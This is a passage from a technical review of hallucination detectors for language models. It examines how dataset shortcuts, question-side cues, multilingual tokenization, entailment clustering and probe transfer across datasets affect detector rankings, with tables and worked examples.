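| RAGTruth | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Of the 30 results where the training and test datasets differ, 21 have AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.55. The highest, 0.73, comes from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench, two datasets that share most of their answers. *PARALLAX* presents this result as transfer within one type of dataset, although it classes HaluEval as teacher-forced and HaluBench as live. Probes trained on MedHallu, Legal or RAGTruth tend to rank HaluBench answers backwards, with AUROCs near one-third. This could happen if a feature that marks false answers in one dataset marks true ones in another.

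The exact values in this table may be unreliable. When DRIFT is trained and tested on HaluEval, it scores 0.64 here but 0.96 in the main results. For MedHallu, it scores 0.40 here, 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a third table. The transfer results seem to come from a different run, possibly one with freshly written HaluEval answers, since 0.64 is close to the rerun's 0.62.

### The score of 0.27 on TruthfulQA

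Activation variance measures how much a model's activations differ across ten samples. A trained probe that uses it has an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this score to the model's confidence in myths, which makes the variance low for hallucinations. That would explain the score if the detector followed a fixed rule that high variance means hallucination. But if low variance marked the myths, a trained probe would learn that from the training labels and score above 0.50.

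Pairing each question with a true and a false answer creates another difficulty. If the ten samples come from the question alone, their variance is the same for both answers, however confident the model is.

The way the researchers split the data may be the real cause of the low AUROC. They balanced the training and test sets by label, but the paper doesn't mention keeping the two answers to each question together. If the split separated them, the true answer about coughing and heart attacks could be in the training set and the false one in the test set. Both would have the same variance features, so a probe that had memorized the true answer as "correct" would wrongly label the false one "correct" too. Over hundreds of questions, this would push the AUROC well below 0.50. The score is therefore doubtful evidence about misconceptions, though Tan and colleagues found on other datasets that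 agreement between samples hides consistent errors.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

Pairing every question with a true and a false answer prevents a detector from predicting the label from the question alone. Most detector studies have only one answer per question, so a detector can use the question to help predict the label. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how much the question alone helps in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*.

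A probe can use three shortcuts to predict which answers are labeled as hallucinations. The first is the subject of the question, since a model may be good at science and bad at history. The second is the question's format, such as whether it is a yes-or-no question. The third comes from incomplete answer keys. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the correct answer "mathematics" is labeled as a hallucination, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have such gaps.

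To isolate these effects, they turned each question into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters. They then trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. Sentence-BERT has little factual knowledge and no access to LLaMA's activations, so the classifier's success has to come from the question. They compared this classifier with a probe on LLaMA's activations at the start of the answer, and with a confidence score. To compute the score, they told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for its first token.

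Then they removed some of the shortcuts. For ParaRel (short factual questions) and Explain (longer answers), they trained and tested on different subject areas. For HotpotQA, they dropped questions with two possible answers. For Mintaka, another set of factual questions, they did both.

| AUROC, LLaMA-3-8B | ParaRel | Mintaka | HotpotQA | Explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, original | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
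| Probe, original | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Confidence, original | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Question only, controlled | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Probe, controlled | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Confidence, controlled | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The probe beats the confidence score on all four original datasets. With the shortcuts reduced, the confidence score beats the probe on the three datasets with short answers, though only narrowly on HotpotQA. The same three reversals occur with the 70-billion-parameter model. Clues in the questions can therefore affect which of two detectors ranks first.

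Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only AUROC from the probe's and treat the difference as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. On the original datasets, the scores in the table give differences of 0.06 for ParaRel, 0.10 for Mintaka and HotpotQA, and 0.15 for Explain. The paper reports 0.09 for Mintaka, which does not match its own scores, and 0.12 for HotpotQA, where they seem to have subtracted HaluEval's question-only score. On the controlled versions, the differences are 0.13 for ParaRel, 0.11 for Mintaka, 0.18 for HotpotQA and 0.07 for Explain. They conclude that probes use more information about the model when the question provides fewer clues.

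Subtraction can produce this pattern even if the information about the model stays the same, because AUROCs do not add up. Suppose the question and the model's internal state provide two independent, normally distributed signals, with AUROCs of $A_Q$ and $A_M$. The best combination of the two has an AUROC of $A$, where

$$\Phi^{-1}(A)^2 = \Phi^{-1}(A_Q)^2 + \Phi^{-1}(A_M)^2$$

and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Let the internal signal alone score 0.70 throughout. If the question alone scores 0.83, the combination scores 0.86 and the remainder is 0.03. If the question alone scores 0.58, the combination scores 0.71 and the remainder is 0.13. So a small remainder on an easily predicted dataset doesn't mean that the probe lacks information about the model.

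Some clues in a question reflect real difficulty rather than how the dataset was built. A question about an obscure village is more likely to get a wrong answer than one about Paris, in a benchmark or in real use. A detector that uses this difference is useful, although it can't tell which answers about obscure villages are right. Clues that come from incomplete answer keys or a dataset's particular mix of formats are less likely to carry over to real use.

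### Final answers in reasoning traces

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some detectors are meant to judge that reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these detectors depend on the reasoning or mainly on the final answer. The FORCE test replaced the final answer in every trace with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. The REMOVE test deleted the steps that announce the answer. Both tests kept the original labels, so a trace that had led to a wrong answer still counted as wrong.

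The researchers ran eight detectors on four benchmarks and five models, with ten traces per question. The table shows results for three of the detectors on Gemma-3-27B. NSN is a version of semantic entropy, and RACE combines the consistency of the reasoning with that of the answers. TRACT, the researchers' own detector, uses features such as hedging, step length and the vocabulary that traces share.

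| AUROC under FORCE / REMOVE | Tracking swapped objects | Graduate-level science | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSN | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| RACE | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.37 / 0.70 |
| TRACT | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

The choice of test can greatly change a method's rank. On the maths problems with GPT-OSS-120B, NSN ties for last place under FORCE but ranks first under REMOVE, with a score of 0.77.

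Zollicoffer and colleagues treat such swings as a sign that detectors rely on artifacts. This is fair for a detector said to judge reasoning, but one meant to find wrong answers can legitimately use the final answer as evidence. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between final answers, and FORCE makes those answers identical, so a score of 0.50 is expected and isn't evidence of a hidden flaw.

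TRACT is also stable partly by design, because it discards the answer announcements before computing its features. Its accuracy is more informative and varies by task. With Amazon's Nova Pro, it scores 0.81 on maths under REMOVE but 0.45 on tracking objects. REMOVE may not hide the answer completely, because the result of a calculation often appears a line before the model announces it.

### Which clues remain when the model writes its own answers

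HaloScope and OpenHalDet both score answers that the model wrote itself. The prompt contains no marked answers, so the teacher-forcing artifact cannot explain why their rankings differ between datasets. The wording of ready-made answers has no direct effect either, but it may have an indirect one. If "no" is usually the right response to TruthfulQA's questions, a probe trained on graded free-form answers could learn to rate answers that begin with "no" as more likely to be correct. Answer length can also remain a clue to correctness, through the grader or the model's own habits.

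Question clues remain in full, and the change of format makes them usable.

| Clue | A true and a false answer to each question | One answer per question, written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of ready-made answers | Present | Absent, except through the model's own style |
| Marked answers in the prompt | Present if the experimenter includes them | Absent |
| Subject or format of the question | No help, as every question has both labels | Present |

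*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* recommends free-form answers because they avoid the shortcuts of multiple choice. That is good advice for measuring a model's accuracy, but in tests of detectors, free-form answers replace those shortcuts with a different kind of clue.

Clues in the questions favour detectors that train on the dataset they are tested on, as the probes in OpenHalDet do. When Seo and colleagues controlled for subject and format, the probe's score fell by between 0.04 and 0.19. The four best probes lead the next detector by about 0.05 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, so question clues could account for that lead. Training a classifier on the same questions, without the answers or activations, would show how much of the lead these clues explain.

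## Questions in several languages

Two of the benchmarks discussed so far draw on multilingual datasets, but neither isolates the effect of language. TyDi QA covers 11 languages, but Du and colleagues used only its English questions. For Llama-2-7b-chat, lexical similarity ranks second of 11 detectors on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.76) and last on TyDi QA (0.44). Language can't have caused that drop, because both sets of questions are in English.

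Belebele is the only multilingual dataset in Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark. It is also multiple-choice, so the low correlation between its detector ranking and TriviaQA's could come from either language or format. OpenHalDet has two English multiple-choice datasets, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, but comparing them with Belebele would not isolate the effect of language, because they have no passages and cover different subjects.

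### How language changes a score

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, tend to break words into more pieces in languages that are rare in their training text. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, counted tokens per byte and found the highest ratios in languages such as Bengali and Urdu, where the models also answered worst. The gap is even wider per letter, because a Bengali letter takes three bytes and an English one takes one.

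Splitting an answer into more tokens can lower its perplexity even when the model is equally unsure of the answer. Suppose a model is unsure which of two towns is correct, so the first token of its answer has a probability of 0.5 and each later token has 0.98. If the name has two tokens, the perplexity is 1.43, but if it has eight, the perplexity is 1.11. Other effects raise perplexity. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, report that token probabilities are lower and more spread out in Arabic than in English, which they attribute to Arabic's complex word forms.

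A shift in detector scores that affects every answer in a language equally doesn't change the AUROC within that language, but it matters when a researcher pools several languages into one test. On questions about capitals, Llama-3.3-70B was right 86% of the time in English and 37% in Bengali. In a pooled test with 100 answers from each language, a detector that only gave Bengali answers a higher score than English ones would have an AUROC of 0.76, but 0.50 within each language.

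A model with weaker knowledge also makes different kinds of errors. If the additional errors in Bengali are mostly guesses, sampling detectors should perform better under the mixture rule. But the model may also become less sure of its correct answers, which would cancel some of that improvement. For Mistral-24B on the capitals questions, Datta and colleagues found that the average entropy of the first token rose from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu.

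Datta and colleagues found that models often replied in English to questions in other languages, so the researchers wrote instructions in each language telling the model to answer in that language. Without such instructions, some samples might name a town in Latin letters and others might name the same town in Bengali letters, and lexical similarity would treat these as different answers.

Language can also affect stated confidence, because a word such as "probably" may not have an exact equivalent in another language. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) collected the probabilities that people assign to such expressions in seven languages. It reports a systematic gap between English and the other languages in how well several confidence methods work.

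### One question in English and Bengali

Datta and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Saint George Parish in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The model correctly answered Kingstown, which has two spellings in Bengali. It wrote কিংসটাউন, but the reference answer was কিংস্টাউন, which joins the letters for "s" and "t" into one character. The grader looked for the reference spelling inside the model's answer, so it marked the correct answer wrong.

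The same variation can distort semantic entropy. Suppose the model gives five samples in each language, all meaning Kingstown. In English, three are "Kingstown" and two are "It's Kingstown". In Bengali, three use the first spelling and two use the second.

Semantic entropy puts two answers in one cluster only if an entailment model predicts that each implies the other. A common choice, which *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also uses, is DeBERTa-large-MNLI, whose training pairs are in English. If the model recognises the English paraphrase but misses the Bengali one in either direction, the Bengali answers split into clusters with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the semantic entropy is

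$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) = 0.67.$$

| Five samples | Meanings | Clusters found | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Kingstown in two phrasings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bengali, Kingstown in two spellings | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Bengali, a guess split 3–2 between two towns | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |

When paraphrases are wrongly split into separate clusters, a consistently correct answer gets the same score as a real guess. Requiring each answer to imply the other makes such splits more likely. If the entailment model misses 5% of true implications, and its misses are independent, it splits about 10% of paraphrase pairs. If it misses 20%, it splits 36%.

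This fault already occurs in English. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how failing to detect that one answer implies another creates too many clusters and inflates entropy, particularly for short TriviaQA answers. An entailment model that works poorly in Bengali could also make the opposite mistake and group answers that name two different towns, which would hide that the answering model was guessing.

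Datta and colleagues used LaBSE instead of the English entailment model to group answers, so the semantic entropy results below don't measure the harm that an English entailment model would do. LaBSE represents sentences from many languages as vectors, and they grouped answers whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.75, a threshold that native speakers helped choose. Similarity is a looser test than implication, so two sentences that differ only in the name of a town might still be grouped together.

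### Benchmarks with different questions in each language

In an early study from 2024, Haoqiang Kang, Terra Blevins and Luke Zettlemoyer compared metrics for finding factual errors in generated biographies. Word-overlap metrics worked badly. Entailment metrics agreed with human judgments in many settings but failed in lower-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) presents Mu-SHROOM, a competition to mark the false parts of answers in 14 languages. The answers came from 38 models, and people labelled the errors.

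*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduces PsiloQA, a larger dataset also in 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions from randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, other models answered without the passages, and GPT-4o marked the false spans in their answers. The questions are not translations of each other, so topic and difficulty can vary along with language. The table gives average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks the characters of an answer by how likely they are to be false.

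| Detector | English | Spanish | Catalan | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| mmBERT, trained on PsiloQA | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Focus is a likelihood detector that adjusts each token's uncertainty to account for uncertainty about earlier tokens. LettuceDetect is a small model, trained on English examples, that checks an answer against a passage. It scores 0.10 below Focus in English and 0.27 below in Hindi, as one would expect from English-only training. But similarity to English can't explain every result, because LettuceDetect scores well above Focus in Catalan and below it in Spanish, even though the two languages are closely related.

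Comparing scores across languages is riskier than comparing detectors within a language. A detector that guesses at random has an average precision close to the share of text that is false, so scores rise when there are more errors. Another of the paper's measures suggests how much this share varies between languages. It is the number of characters that are both flagged and false, divided by the number that are flagged, false or both. Focus and two simpler likelihood detectors all score exactly 45.69% on it in English and 53.13% in Finnish. They would tie like this if their thresholds flagged the whole of every answer, and the scores would then equal the average share of false text. In Catalan, all three score about 28%.

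Rykov and colleagues also tested mmBERT on Mu-SHROOM, which has about 100 to 150 test answers per language. On the same measure, the model scored 58% in English, 72% in Hindi and 38% in Chinese, so the scores don't simply follow the amount of text available in a language.

Language and answering model are also hard to separate in PsiloQA. Rykov and colleagues drew 100 test answers for each pairing of a language and a model, so the 2,897 test answers cover only about 29 pairings of the 14 languages and 24 models. Most languages therefore probably had different models answering. The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on only 100 answers, all in English.

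In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) created artificial errors in 215 languages and trained detectors for 30 European ones. They then used the detectors to estimate how often five models hallucinate in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The estimated rates were highest in Icelandic, where up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained an error. Some of that difference could come from the detectors, since more false alarms in Icelandic would also raise the estimated rate.

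### The same questions in five languages

Datta and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of language. They translated English questions about capitals, countries and official languages into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, with about 2,500 questions of each type per language. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters gave short free-form answers. The detectors were semantic entropy, probes trained separately for each language, and a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares word sequences.

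These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about which country a place is in:

| Detector | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, trained in the same language | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The probe ranks first in every language, but the order of the other two detectors varies. SelfCheckGPT leads semantic entropy by 0.08 in German and trails it by 0.18 in Bengali. On the capitals questions, with the same model, semantic entropy leads in English and trails in the other four languages, so it would be wrong to conclude that it suits lower-resource languages.

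The SelfCheckGPT results are more trustworthy for Llama-3.1-8B than for some of the other models. According to the paper's text, changing the number of samples from 10 to 20 barely affects AUROC, with standard errors below 0.01. That is true of Llama-3.1-8B, but the appendix lists standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19 for the two Mistral models on the English capitals questions.

Averaged over the four models, accuracy on the capitals questions falls from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu, while the AUROC of the activation probe falls only from 0.79 to 0.70. Datta and colleagues conclude that performance drops much less for detectors than for the models themselves. The comparison slightly understates the detectors' decline because chance AUROC is 0.5. The probe loses almost a third of its advantage over chance, which is still less than the two-thirds drop in accuracy.

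Some of the drop may come from grading. The researchers checked 50 of Llama-3.3-70B's answers to the capitals questions by hand in each language and agreed with the automatic grader on 90% in English and 82% in Bengali. Most of the grader's mistakes in Bengali were correct answers marked wrong because they were spelled differently from the reference. In English, it mostly accepted wrong answers that contained the reference, as when a reply about Houghton County named the wrong county seat but repeated the word "Houghton".

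If all the mistakes were of these kinds and unrelated to the detector's scores, then by the earlier rule for grader errors, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 in both languages would have a measured AUROC of 0.77 in English and 0.71 in Bengali. The activation probe's measured scores are 0.80 and 0.69, so grading errors could account for about half the gap. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 answers per language.

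Translating the answers as well as the questions keeps the errors the same in every language. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) did this in *MultiHaluDet* with ready-made answers from HaluEval and TriviaQA. With Mistral-7B on HaluEval, the highest score from an existing detector was 0.95 in English, 0.92 in French, 0.78 in Bengali and 0.62 in Amharic. Since the errors are the same, this fall probably reflects how poorly the model represents text in those languages. Alvi and colleagues don't name the detector behind each score, so their results don't show whether the ranking changed. The translated answers may also have kept HaluEval's length clue.

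### Probes trained in English

Labelled answers are scarce in most languages, so a developer might train a probe in English and use it in the others. Datta and colleagues tested this with a probe on the output of the model's attention layers. The table gives AUROCs on the capitals questions, averaged over the four models.

| Detector | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
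| Probe, trained in the same language | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Probe, trained in all five languages | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Probe, trained in English | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The English-trained probe beats both sampling detectors in English but does worse than both in the other four languages. Training on all five languages recovers almost all of the lost performance, so the activations contain useful information in each language, but a probe trained only on English doesn't extract it well.

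Datta and colleagues explain this with a one-dimensional example. Suppose that in English, activations average −5 for hallucinations and 5 for correct answers, while in Urdu they average 10 for hallucinations and −10 for correct answers. If the spread around each average is small, a threshold at 0 separates the two groups almost perfectly in either language. But a probe trained on English would classify positive values as correct, and so misclassify nearly every Urdu answer.

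Results for individual models range from no loss to something like that reversal. Alansari and colleagues translated TruthfulQA into Arabic, kept 772 questions that survived translation, and had GPT-4o grade the answers because BLEURT works poorly in Arabic. They trained a detector on features of each model's activations, attention and token probabilities. These are its AUROCs on the Arabic answers:

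| Model | Trained on Arabic | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The detector transfers worst with ALLaM and SILMA, whose developers focused on Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on a more balanced mix of languages represent Arabic and English more similarly. Before testing, they rescaled the features in each language separately to make them comparable. Anyone using this method would need a batch of answers in the new language, but not labels for them.

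Answer format also matters here. On multiple-choice science questions, Datta and colleagues' English-trained probe still scored about 0.62 in Hindi and Bengali, ahead of both sampling detectors. The probe uses activations from the first token of the answer, which on these questions should be a letter from A to D in every language. That may make the activations more alike across languages than when the answer starts with a name in another script. A multiple-choice benchmark such as Belebele could therefore make English-trained probes seem to transfer to other languages better than they do.

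### Separating language from topic, format and difficulty

A cleaner experiment would ask the same models the same questions in every language and have them give free-form answers. Half of the questions might start out in English and the rest in the other languages, so that the topics don't all reflect the interests of English speakers. People should check the translations, especially of names, because Datta and colleagues found that some translation systems turned the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future". Native speakers should list the acceptable spellings of each answer before grading.

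Also asking the same questions in multiple-choice form would give four conditions for each pair of languages. Comparing the two formats within one language would then show the effect of format, and comparing the two languages within one format would show the effect of language.

Parallel questions still differ in difficulty, because a model may answer correctly in English but not in Bengali. One remedy is to repeat the analysis on questions that the model gets right in both languages or wrong in both, which makes the labels identical. This requires a large dataset. Llama-3.3-70B got only 14% of the 2,500 English capitals questions wrong, so at most 350 could be wrong in both languages.

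To test whether the order changes or all scores merely fall, a researcher can compare the gap between two detectors across two languages. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the detectors' AUROCs, the quantity to estimate is

$$D = (A_1 - A_2)_{\text{German}} - (A_1 - A_2)_{\text{Bengali}}.$$

If both detectors lose the same amount, $D$ is 0. For SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on the country questions with Llama-3.1-8B, $D$ is 0.08 − (−0.18) = 0.26. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions, with all their translations, would give a confidence interval. The data split for a probe also needs to keep each question's translations together, or the probe could learn from the English version that the model gets the question wrong.

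The last step is to replace one component at a time while keeping the answers fixed. Running semantic entropy with an English entailment model and then with a multilingual one would measure how much false clusters worsen detection. Training probes in English, in the target language and in both would measure how much English-only training worsens it. Another condition could mix languages within a question, as many bilingual people do. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses this design for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with probes trained on each language separately.

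## Detectors trained on one dataset and used on another

When Datta and colleagues used an English-trained probe in four other languages, it fell behind both sampling detectors. Probes show similar losses when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another in the same language. These losses affect rankings because OpenHalDet and many other comparisons train a probe on part of a dataset and test it on the rest, while perplexity and semantic entropy use no labels.

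### What a probe learns from its own dataset

Probes can score very high under this arrangement. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, while sampling detectors score near chance. The comparison favours the probes because the paper reports each probe's best layer and attributes the weak sampling results to its own evaluation protocol, and because HaluEval's false answers are recognisable by their length. But labels would help a probe even on a cleaner dataset, since it can learn from them which topics the model gets wrong, which question formats lead to errors and which kinds of error are common.

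The responses in RAGTruth come from three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarizing documents and turning structured data into prose (data-to-text). *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. Using only the task, this rule reached an AUROC of 0.71 on Llama-2-7B's responses, against 0.70 for SAPLMA.

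The paper's other figures explain this score. They imply 150 test responses per task, with 123 hallucinations in data-to-text, 52 in question answering and 51 in summaries. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 hallucinations (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 correct responses (12.1%). Counting ties as half a point gives

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{0.544 - 0.121}{2} = 0.71.$$

A probe can easily learn the same rule. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a data format, and a simple classifier trained on Llama's activations recognised them without error. Dubanowska and colleagues' hallucination probe scored 0.80 when the three tasks were pooled, but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task.

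Learning a dataset's cues is different from memorizing its answers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on 15,090 RAGTruth responses. With a separate weight for every activation, the probes fit the training data almost perfectly, with AUROCs as high as 0.9995, but scored only 0.79 to 0.85 on new responses. Compressing the activations to 512 features raised the test scores to 0.88–0.89 and nearly closed the gap between training and test scores. Testing on unseen answers from the same dataset reveals memorization, but it can't reveal that a probe has learned to associate JSON with hallucination, because that association also holds in the test answers.

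### Three tests

Let $T_{ij}$ be the AUROC of a probe trained on dataset $i$ and tested on dataset $j$. A same-dataset test measures $T_{jj}$, using different answers for training and testing. A transfer test measures $T_{ij}$ for two different datasets. A leave-one-out test trains the probe on every dataset except $j$ and tests it on $j$.

The loss from lacking labels on dataset $j$ is

$$\text{loss} = T_{jj} - T_{ij}.$$

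Comparing the probe's score on the new dataset, $T_{ij}$, with its score on the original dataset, $T_{ii}$, can mislead because the new dataset may be easier. To check whether the probe still outranks a detector that needs no labels, the experimenter must also run that detector on dataset $j$.

Leave-one-out tests most closely match the situation of a developer who has several labelled datasets and a new application. Training on several datasets also makes a probe less likely to rely on a cue that works in only one of them.

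### How a probe falls below chance

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and a probe uses whether the model hesitated and whether it answered "yes" as its two features. On both datasets A and B, the model hesitates on 60% of its hallucinations and 40% of its correct answers. On dataset A, it answers "yes" too often, so 80% of its hallucinations and 20% of its correct answers are "yes". On dataset B, 20% of its hallucinations and 80% of its correct answers are "yes". On each dataset, the two features are independent among hallucinations and among correct answers.

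A logistic regression trained on A gives "yes" more than three times the weight of hesitation. Rounding the weights to 3 points and 1 point does not change the order of the scores:

| Hesitated | Answered "yes" | Score | Hallucinations, A | Correct, A | Hallucinations, B | Correct, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 8% | 48% | 32% | 12% |
| Yes | No | 1 | 12% | 32% | 48% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 3 | 32% | 12% | 8% | 48% |
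| Yes | Yes | 4 | 48% | 8% | 12% | 32% |

The probe's AUROC is 0.83 on A and 0.23 on B. Hesitation alone would score 0.60 on both, so the probe uses a useful signal but gives more weight to "yes", a cue whose meaning reverses between the datasets. If the training data included equal numbers of answers from A and B, "yes" would carry no information overall. The probe would then give it no weight and score 0.60 on each dataset.

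### Two studies of "hallucination neurons"

In 2025 Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are enough to predict its hallucinations. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output, then fit a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The neurons with nonzero weights are the "hallucination neurons". Two studies from 2026 tested whether these classifiers transfer, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

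In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained a separate classifier on each of six domains for each of five models, then tested every classifier on all six domains. AUROC averaged 0.783 on the training domain and 0.563 on the others. They describe this as a loss of about 28%, but chance is 0.5, so the classifiers lost 78% of their advantage over chance.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found positive transfer between every pair of three datasets, using the model Gemma 3 4B. BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

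| Trained on | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.721 | 0.868 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.702 | 0.809 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.646 | 0.969 |

All three classifiers score highest on BioASQ. The one trained on TriviaQA scores 0.868 there and 0.811 on TriviaQA itself, but it still does worse on BioASQ than the classifier trained on that dataset, which scores 0.969. On NQ-Open, the TriviaQA classifier scores slightly higher than the one trained on NQ-Open. This is weak evidence that it is better, because scores vary between runs, and another run of the NQ-Open classifier scored only 0.628.

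The studies differ in several ways that could affect transfer:

| | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Trivia, case law, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement, software vulnerabilities | Trivia, web searches, biomedicine |
| Answer format | Free text for trivia, fixed choices for the rest | Free text |
| Counted as a hallucination | A wrong answer | A question with ten wrong samples out of ten |
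| Counted as correct | A right answer | A question with ten right samples out of ten |
| Average AUROC, same dataset | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Average AUROC, another dataset | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Meaning of "gap" | Same-dataset AUROC minus transfer AUROC | AUROC minus 0.5 |

The results conflict partly because the two papers use different baselines. Cavus and colleagues call transfer positive when it beats 0.5, and Vaddi and Vaddi's average result is also positive by that standard. The classifiers of Cavus and colleagues lose 0.10 on average by Vaddi and Vaddi's standard. Neither paper's transfer results include a detector that needs no labels, so they don't show whether a transferred classifier would still outrank perplexity.

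The choice of datasets and labels probably explains much of the remaining difference between 0.73 and 0.56. Cavus and colleagues used only short factual questions, and kept only those that the model got right either ten times out of ten or never. Vaddi and Vaddi's "hallucinations" include misjudging the sentiment of a financial sentence and overlooking a flaw in a program, which have little in common with recalling a false fact.

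Question format may also explain why detectors transfer better between some of Vaddi and Vaddi's domains than others. The best results, 0.70 and 0.72, are between law and science, the only two domains with multiple-choice questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest a different explanation, that both domains involve structured reasoning.

Some classifiers scored far below chance. With Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on software vulnerabilities scored 0.21 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. There may be a simpler explanation, because both tasks have only two possible answers. If the model's errors were mostly one answer on software vulnerabilities and mostly the other on moral judgement, a classifier that recognised the answer would tend to mistake correct answers for errors and errors for correct answers,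 as in the example above.

Individual results in this study are unreliable because each test set had only 26 to 264 answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the trivia classifier scored 0.876 on moral judgement and the moral-judgement classifier scored 0.805, but that test had 26 answers. The paper's tables also give two different scores, 0.890 and 0.662, for the same model's financial classifier on its own domain. The average over 150 transfer results is more reliable.

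The results of Cavus and colleagues weaken Vaddi and Vaddi's conclusion that each domain has its own population of hallucination neurons. The classifiers for NQ-Open and BioASQ had no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open classifier scored 0.809 on BioASQ. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with unselected neurons. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty selects among them more or less arbitrarily.

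### From RAGTruth to other datasets

Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth also give conflicting results on other datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five methods on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where all five scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Rathmayr and colleagues tested their probes on HaluEval without training on it. Their ranges cover four language models whose activations they used.

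| Task | RAGTruth | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.86–0.87 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Summaries | 0.77–0.84 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Dialogue | – | 0.68–0.80 |

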